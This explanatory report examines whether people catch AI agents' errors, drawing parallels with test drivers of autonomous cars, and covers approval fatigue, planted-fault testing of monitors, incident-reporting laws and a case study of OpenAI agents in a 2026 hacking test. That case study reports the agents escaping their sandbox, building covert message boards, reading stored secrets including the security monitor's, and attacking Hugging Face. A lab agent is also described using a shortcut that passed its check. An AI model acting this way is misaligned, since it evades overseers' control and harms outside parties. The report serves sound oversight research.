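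Independent emergency braking doesn't improve attention, but it has the clearest evidence of preventing this particular crash. That evidence includes Volvo's simulations and a closed-course re-creation by the British organisation Thatcham Research, which used the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a block on dangerous actions that works whether or not anyone is watching, such as an account that lacks permission to delete backups.

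## Whether people catch the errors of AI agents

A test driver has to catch a car's mistakes while the car is moving. Someone supervising an AI agent can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent work, or review the result afterward. Many companies depend on people doing this well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

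Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that people would catch agents' errors. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people often can't do the oversight that government policies assign to them, and that such policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as a sign that poorly designed oversight can make a team less effective. Green's and Vaccaro's papers mostly concern AI that gives people advice or predictions, but researchers have since begun to test how well people supervise agents that act.

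### Approving an action beforehand

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported 97%. The company thinks many users click "approve" by reflex. The acceptance rate alone can't show this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

Other figures from Anthropic make its explanation more convincing. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting a task, so they do not approve everything. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to read, although a user may reject one just because they prefer a different approach. Many users have also chosen to see fewer requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

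Anthropic then tested approvals directly, using a research vendor that hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check that now replaces most approvals, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that testers refused.

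Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had handled 50 or more requests. Fatigue or automation complacency could explain the drop.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its product, and it did not report how often testers refused harmless commands. Such refusals must be rare in ordinary use, since users refuse only 3% of all requests. Even if real users catch dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

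Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

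The classifier makes mistakes too. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" some work without meaning it to overwrite the project's history. A user who read the permission request would know whether they had agreed to that. Anthropic therefore still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

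### Watching a run

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 study by Anthropic. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among users with about 750 sessions, and that users go from interrupting in about 5% of turns to 9% as they gain experience.

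These users may have moved from approving to watching, though this may have less to do with trust than with settings. Manual approval was the default at the time, and Anthropic notes, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have changed that setting to suit their preferences. Neither figure measures how many errors the users caught.

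Direct evidence is scarcer on watching agents work than on approving their actions. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that used a web browser. Each participant ran three tasks at once, as people tend to do when an agent is slow. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again as often as they liked.

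One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at that task at the right moment.

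People supervising several agents will miss things simply because they have several to watch. But one participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway, so looking at the screen more often wouldn't have prevented that error.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that a person working with a team of agents on live experiments detected 12% of the worker agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. The person would not necessarily have missed all the others, because another agent may have caught them first. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Because human and automated checks can catch different errors, they may be worth combining even when the person catches fewer.

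### Reviewing finished work with planted errors

Reviewers have more time than people approving commands, and they can test the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how much this helps. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements without making the checks fail. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

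Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. Their confidence was about as high when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little about whether they had missed one.

The time participants took was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it. When they resolved the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Many who missed a defect ran generic checks instead of testing the requirement that the code broke.

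Programming skill also mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Companies should therefore probably choose reviewers who know the work itself, not just people who use agents a lot.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. Across all tasks, participants did about equally well before and after seeing an obvious defect.

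Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three solutions. This feedback may have helped, but they had also had more practice.

### Whether summaries and explanations help

An agent's full record can be too long to read, so many products summarise it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary in their second study. Twelve people judged whether an agent's answers were correct, with two wrong answers and one correct answer for each kind of summary.

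| Type of summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

False alarms were uncommon, since even the lowest figure for correct answers means that only two of the 12 people wrongly rejected one. The larger problem was that people accepted wrong answers. They often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made this especially easy because it showed sensible steps without showing whether the agent had carried them out properly. The checklist worked best but took the longest. However, each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

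The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

A clearer summary can therefore make oversight worse if it makes people more confident without revealing the errors. A list of assumptions seems more promising than an account of the steps, because it gives the reviewer something specific to question. The line "youth price estimated, official price not found" would have exposed the most common aquarium error. But an agent can't list a guess it doesn't recognise as one, and in the second study the researchers wrote the summaries by hand.

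### Reviewing code across a company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to code review at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Colleagues normally review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, before merging it into the shared code.

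| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The 564 developers who were active for at least three months wrote 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer commented on as many pull requests as before and approved about twice as many without comment.

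The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. A manager might conclude that quality had held up and that less human review did no harm.

A flat revert rate doesn't show that code quality has held steady, because staff have to notice a defect before they can revert it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them have serious defects, and staff find and revert 10. The revert rate is 1%. A year later it merges 2,000 changes a month, of which 80 have serious defects, but staff are busier and find and revert only 20. The revert rate is still 1%, but the number of undiscovered defects has risen from 10 to 60 a month.

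Staff can also fix a defect without reverting the change. Some defects, such as a security hole or code that is hard to maintain, may not cause trouble for years. The merge rate is even less informative than the revert rate, because lenient reviewers would merge more. He and colleagues take their results as evidence that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out hidden problems. The automated reviewers may have caught many of the defects that people no longer looked for, but the study didn't measure how many defects the automated reviewers or the people found.

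Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code than towards other code. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The volume of work seems a better explanation for the fall in human review.

Studies of other projects give a mixed picture:

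- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat the code.
- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most pull requests by people working with AI without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster than core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI.
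- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although projects merged the agents' work faster.

All of these studies measure activity. They can't replace experiments with planted errors, because people may discuss work at length and still miss a defect, or read it carefully and approve it without comment.

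### Scientists who oversee agents

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It divides oversight into three practices. In *post-hoc auditing*, people wait until an agent has finished and then reconstruct what it did. In *real-time monitoring*, they observe and correct it during the run. In *steering*, they set its instructions, limits and permissions before it starts.

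The laboratory's work on fruit flies shows why auditors have to check how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had produced the number.

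An audit of this kind can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Passi and Singh also warn against relying on an agent's own explanation of its steps, because it may be incomplete or wrong.

Passi and Singh recommend showing people who monitor an agent a few cues that would reveal an important problem, rather than everything the agent does. One researcher, whom they call Ryo, used a plot of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs should alternate as the fly walks, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong with the analysis. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, which could happen if it overlooked that some programming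 languages count from zero and others from one.

Steering can prevent some errors by limiting which files an agent may use or specifying the method. But people have to anticipate what could go wrong, and writing out every step removes much of the benefit of using an agent. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to specify. If the instructions contained most of the method, a good result would be weak evidence of what the agent could do by itself.

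Passi and Singh conclude that companies shouldn't leave oversight to individual users. They recommend that companies that build agents make it easy to trace each part of an output to the steps that produced it, and that companies that use agents give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a run. This resembles Green's earlier argument that institutions should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

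The study is good evidence of how errors escape notice, but not of how often they do. Its cases come from one team in one laboratory, whose job was to test agents. The team was looking for errors and knew the correct method, so it probably found more than a busy scientist would. It also didn't watch the agents continuously. Ryo's plot illustrates what someone could monitor, but the study doesn't test whether people using such a plot would catch errors during a run.

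### Reading a road and reading a log

A test driver who is watching the road will usually recognise a dangerous mistake, because most adults can see at a glance that a car is heading for a pedestrian. Road scenes can still mislead people, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed. An AI agent's mistake may not be obvious from its log. To notice that the agent used one fly instead of the whole group, a reviewer has to know how biologists analyse such data and what this laboratory wanted.

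An attentive supervisor can therefore miss an agent's error while looking straight at it. This limits how much companies can borrow from driver monitoring, such as the gaze cameras in Uber's test cars, to check on people who supervise agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that neither gaze nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the tasks where participants resolved a defect from those where they missed it.

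People supervising agents have one advantage over drivers because they can often pause the work while they review it. A driver who takes over may have only seconds to understand the traffic, but a paused agent can usually wait half an hour while someone reads its log, or until the next morning for a colleague who knows the subject. A company loses this advantage if it lets the agent carry on during the review or gives the reviewer so much other work that they have only a minute to decide.

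## Testing, recording and reporting on the monitoring itself

Reviewers given half an hour to read an agent's log may still miss the error in it. A company can't count the errors nobody notices, so to estimate how many its staff miss, someone has to show them logs with known errors and count how many they find.

### Planting known faults

A planted fault is a mistake that a tester introduces on purpose, without telling the staff when it will appear or what form it will take. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its testers' permission requests. A company can test its own staff the same way during ordinary shifts.

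A planted fault has to be harmless if nobody catches it. For a remote assistant, the tester can put a recorded request into the live queue, such as a picture of a school bus with its stop arms out, with no real car waiting for the answer. For someone who approves an agent's actions, the system can show a request to delete a backup and discard the command if the person approves it. A tester can't make a car swerve towards a cyclist to see whether the test driver reacts, so that kind of test has to be done in a simulator or on a closed course, where drivers will probably be more alert than on an ordinary shift.

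Staff should know that the company plants faults, but the tester should reveal each fault only after the person monitoring has responded. If people can recognise a drill, they may do well in drills but dismiss a real attack as another drill.

The test also needs harmless cases. An assistant who answers "Yes" to every question about school buses would catch every planted bus, but would also leave cars waiting behind ordinary parked vehicles.

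How often faults are planted also affects the result, because people tend to look harder for things they often find. If a reviewer normally sees one real fault a month but gets five planted ones a day during a test week, the test will probably overestimate how well they do the rest of the year. Spreading the planted faults over several months gives a fairer estimate. A company could also keep planting faults indefinitely, and any extra alertness would then improve its everyday monitoring.

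### How many faults are enough

Suppose a team catches all ten planted faults. This is weak evidence, because a team that misses one fault in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. The general formula is:

chance of no misses = (1 − miss rate)^(number of faults)

A team that misses 5% of faults has a 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, chance of catching all 59 faults in a test. A team that catches all 59 can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 5%. With 58 faults, the chance is 5.1%, just above the 5% limit for that claim.

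| Claim at 95% confidence | Planted faults needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the team misses one fault, the test must include 93 faults in total to support the 5% claim. The company should set the number of faults before testing starts. Otherwise it could start again after each miss and report only the run that went well.

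The formula assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Catching 59 obvious faults is weak evidence that staff will catch subtle ones. Results from the day shift may not apply at night, so a company that wants to make the claim for its night staff needs to test them with 59 faults at night. Automated monitors are easier to test, because a company can replay thousands of recorded faults through them at little cost.

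### Timing, broken links and surges

Noticing a fault helps only if the person can stop it in time. The tester should start the clock when the fault first becomes visible and stop it when the system can no longer do the harm. If the agent's job is still running on another computer after the person clicks "stop", the clock should keep running. A response that comes too late should count as a miss. If the tester plants 59 faults and staff stop all of them in time, the company can claim with 95% confidence that staff stop more than 95% of such faults in time.

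The tester should also cut the communication link without warning to check whether the vehicle reaches its safe state and whether the staff notice the loss of contact. A frozen picture is a harder test than a blank screen because staff can mistake it for live video. For an agent, the tester can stop the flow of logs to the monitor. If the agent keeps working, nobody is supervising it, and staff may take the lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

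A rehearsal of many failures at once should use whichever staff are on duty. The company could send them several hundred simulated requests at the same time and record how long the last one waits, while a separate group handles real requests. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to explain in the safety case how they test their incident-response plans, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an emergency, can show whether they know the plan, but not how long the queue would get.

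Test results apply only to the arrangement tested. When Uber removed the second employee from its test cars, for example, results from two-person crews would have been weak evidence of how a driver performs alone. A company that updates its software every week can't run 59 tests on people each time. It could replay recorded faults through its automated monitors after every update, and repeat the human tests when a change affects what people see, how much work they have or how fast the system acts.

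### Why most alerts can be false

Even a reviewer who does well on planted faults can raise mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. If an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, a reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will raise 80 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
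| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,078 | 97,922 | 100,000 |

About 4% of the flags (80 of 2,078) are correct. A flagged action is still much more likely to be harmful than an average one, at about 1 in 26 compared with 1 in 1,000. But an engineer who responds to the flags will usually find nothing wrong. There is about a 37% chance that the next 25 flags are all false, and a 14% chance that the next 50 are.

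After 50 false alarms in a row, the engineer may give the next alert only a quick look, although it is as likely to be real as the first one. If the engineer then dismisses half of the real alerts, the company stops only 40 of the 100 harmful actions. A test of the reviewer alone would still show a catch rate of 80%, so planted faults should go through the whole process, including the engineer's response to the alert.

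A second independent check with the same error rates would keep 64 of the 80 real flags and about 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so about 62% of the remaining alerts would be real. However, the two checks together would miss 36 harmful actions instead of 20. This is a reasonable trade for mistakes that can be undone later, but not for those that are irreversible or need an immediate response.

### What to record

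California requires test vehicles to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form that nobody can edit, and requires the data to be kept for three years. The data show what the car detected, but not necessarily what a remote assistant saw. To investigate an answer like the one in Austin, a company would need the images as they appeared on the assistant's screen, the question, the answer and the time of each.

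For an agent, the equivalent record would include its actions, the alerts, and what people did about them. The agent must not be able to change this record. The record should include dismissed alerts, because a later investigation may show that some were real.

Investigators need the full record. The Assembly Committee on Transportation says the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its crash video before the part where the car dragged a pedestrian.

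### What vehicle companies must report

California used to require yearly reports on "disengagements" during testing. A disengagement meant that the system had switched off after detecting a failure, or that someone had switched it off for safety. The 2026 regulations replaced these with several more specific reports, most of which are monthly:

- *System failures:* each time a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably.
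- *Immobilisations:* each time a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it.
- *Hard braking:* certain sudden slowdowns during testing, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
- *Miles:* the distance each vehicle drives in autonomous mode.

A company must report a system failure even if a simulation suggests that the car would have been fine without the driver, so it can't use simulations to shorten the list of failures. But it still has to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or just out of caution. The report also leaves out failures that the driver didn't notice, so a distracted driver could produce a better record than an attentive one.

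Before companies had to file immobilisation reports, the DMV learned of these incidents only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Companies must now say how long the vehicle was stuck, what remote staff tried, and whether it blocked emergency crews.

However, a car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on may not count as immobilised. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut, but probably at most about 64 would meet the regulation's definition, because the cars drove on by themselves after the other stops. The reporting form also covers vehicles that moved on a remote assistant's command, so the DMV may expect companies to report some of those other stops.

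For collisions, California uses the same report as the federal government. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if it:

- kills someone or sends anyone to hospital;
- involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- sets off an air bag;
- requires a tow truck.

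Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage are included only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by arguing that the system switched off just before impact. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Companies must also act on unverified allegations, including media reports, so they can't delay a report by not investigating. They can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or false reports.

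NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) confirmed in May that the agency would keep the order in its current form while planning a permanent regulation. The agency declined to add near-misses, total mileage or independent verification, partly because of the burden on companies. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. It also checks police reports, media reports and complaints for crashes that companies did not report.

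The order would not have required a report on the Austin school-bus incident, because there was no crash. In California, a similar incident would not count as an immobilisation. It would not count as a system failure either, because no test driver took over. A police officer who saw it could issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company would have to pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. Without such a notice, a remote assistant's wrong answer might not appear in any routine report.

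### What AI developers must report

AI incident laws have much higher thresholds. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
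- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By comparison, the damage threshold for a monthly crash report is $1,000. A model's deception can count without causing any damage, but only if it demonstrates an increased catastrophic risk.

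| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
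| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; the voluntary code allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the main difference Pozza, Scott and White point out between New York's and California's rules on incident reports is New York's shorter deadline. They also say the final version of New York's law aligns some key definitions with California's. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

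Illinois's SB 315 also includes incident reporting. Its annual audits could check whether a developer's process for identifying incidents works. This matters because developers decide for themselves whether an event meets the legal definition.

The public will learn less about AI incidents than about car crashes. NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, with some redactions, but California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, starting January 1, 2027. New York's financial regulator will publish an annual report starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

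### Whether the July 2026 breach met the state definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the company Hugging Face. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Bailey claims that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the laws of California, Illinois or New York, but he doesn't analyse the wording of any of those laws.

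The claim is correct for New York, because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

SB 53 was already in force in California and covers incidents during a developer's internal use of a model. But Bailey's account mentions no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. That rules out the categories that require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and leaves only the category on deception.

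It is not clear whether the breach fits that category. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls by exploiting a flaw in the software meant to contain them, but it is less clear that this was a "deceptive technique" against OpenAI. Hugging Face reported decoy activity, but that was part of the attack on Hugging Face. The case would be much stronger with evidence that the agents had also hidden their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

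OpenAI could also rely on the exception for evaluations, because the test was meant to elicit hacking. A regulator could reply that it wasn't meant to elicit deception of OpenAI or an escape onto the internet. The regulator would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack on a real company is some evidence of this, since the law lists such attacks as a possible source of catastrophe.

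Bailey is therefore probably right about California, but "would not have triggered" is too definite. His claim about Illinois also needs to be checked against SB 315's definition of an incident and the date its reporting duty begins. In the EU, the code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems the closest match, but the AI Act excludes testing before release, so it is unclear whether the duty would apply.

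### Figures that companies can flatter

Some figures improve when the monitoring gets worse, or when a company changes what it counts.

| Figure | How it can mislead | What to ask for as well |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by test drivers | Falls if drivers stop noticing failures | Miss rate on planted faults |
| Immobilisations | Leaves out cars that wait a long time and then drive on | All stops in traffic over two minutes |
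| Average response time | Hides a few very long waits | The slowest 1% of responses, including unanswered requests |
| Share of alerts closed on time | Rises if staff dismiss alerts without reading them | Share of planted alerts that staff handle correctly |
| Overall accuracy | Stays high because most actions are harmless | Separate rates for misses and false alarms |
| Reported AI incidents | Stays at zero if nothing meets a high threshold | Escapes and blocked attempts that caused no harm |

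Accuracy is especially misleading. The reviewer in the earlier example is right about 98% of the 100,000 actions. A reviewer who never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them but would miss all 100 harmful ones.

Companies can inflate the results of planted-fault tests too, by choosing easy faults, warning the staff or testing only the best team. An outside evaluator could prevent much of this by choosing the faults and the times. The company would still have to help make the tests safe, but managers shouldn't arrange tests of their own staff.

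## The OpenAI agent tests of summer 2026 as a monitoring failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had already investigated two alerts about agents in its hacking tests, on June 27 and July 5, but the company continued the tests.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. Outside researchers published their findings the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote the outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

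The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

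### What staff saw and when

| Date | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
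| July 5 | An internal software service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of an attack | Hugging Face cut off the attackers on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had broken in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data |
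| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal accounts | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20–21 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, then disclosed its role publicly |

On June 27, the on-call staff learned that something was scanning the network. They also found that agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the evaluation continue. Each agent's task was to attack one assigned program, which gave it no reason to scan OpenAI's own network. But perhaps signs of hacking looked normal to the staff because this was a hacking test.

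The agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before that alert. Staff discovered this only on July 5, after the agents' heavy use made the service fail. They revoked the agents' access and fixed the flaws they had found. By July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents had set up a new message board.

OpenAI says that when staff were making these repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or realise why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information evidently hadn't reached those leaders before the tests restarted.

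The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems. Some of these secrets belonged to the company's security monitoring tool.

At first, staff saw no connection between this activity and Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and it told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

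June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on a weekend, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked on a Saturday. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on duty or whether this affected their decisions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its account quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first was at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13, so they cover about four and a half days, including the preparations:

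387,960 seconds ÷ 17,600 actions ≈ 22 seconds per action

The pace varied a lot. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 1,135 actions for July 10, or one every 76 seconds on average, and 7,677 for July 11, or one every 11 seconds.

METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. If they produced all the recovered actions, each took an average of only about 25, so a person following a single agent could have seen very little of the attack. The true total was probably higher, because Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the logs of one outside computing environment that the agents used.

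If a reviewer needed 30 seconds to judge each action, the actions recovered for July 11 would take 64 hours to review, so three people working around the clock could just about keep up. But nobody had a list of those actions at the time. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board in five days, or one every six seconds on average. Reviewers would have needed software to pick out what mattered.

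No one had to read all this to stop the agents. A single decision to end the evaluation would have applied to every agent in it, and the on-call staff had enough information to consider that decision on June 27. The attack moved too fast for people to follow, but that doesn't explain why the tests were still running.

People had much less time to intervene once the attack began. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11. By 05:04, they had posted working Hugging Face credentials where other agents could use them. A person who needed half an hour to respond to the first extraction would have been too late to stop the agents from posting the credentials, so the best opportunities to intervene came before July 11.

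### Which failures the record supports

The monitoring could have failed because no alert went off, because staff misunderstood an alert, because no rule forced them to stop the tests, or because nobody could quickly tell whose agents were responsible. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

The record most clearly supports the explanation that staff received an alert but did not understand it. On June 27 they identified the evaluation and the message board but misjudged the danger. On July 5 they treated the problem mainly as a flaw in one piece of software. They fixed that flaw, but the agents still had the same tasks and incentives to look for another way out. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

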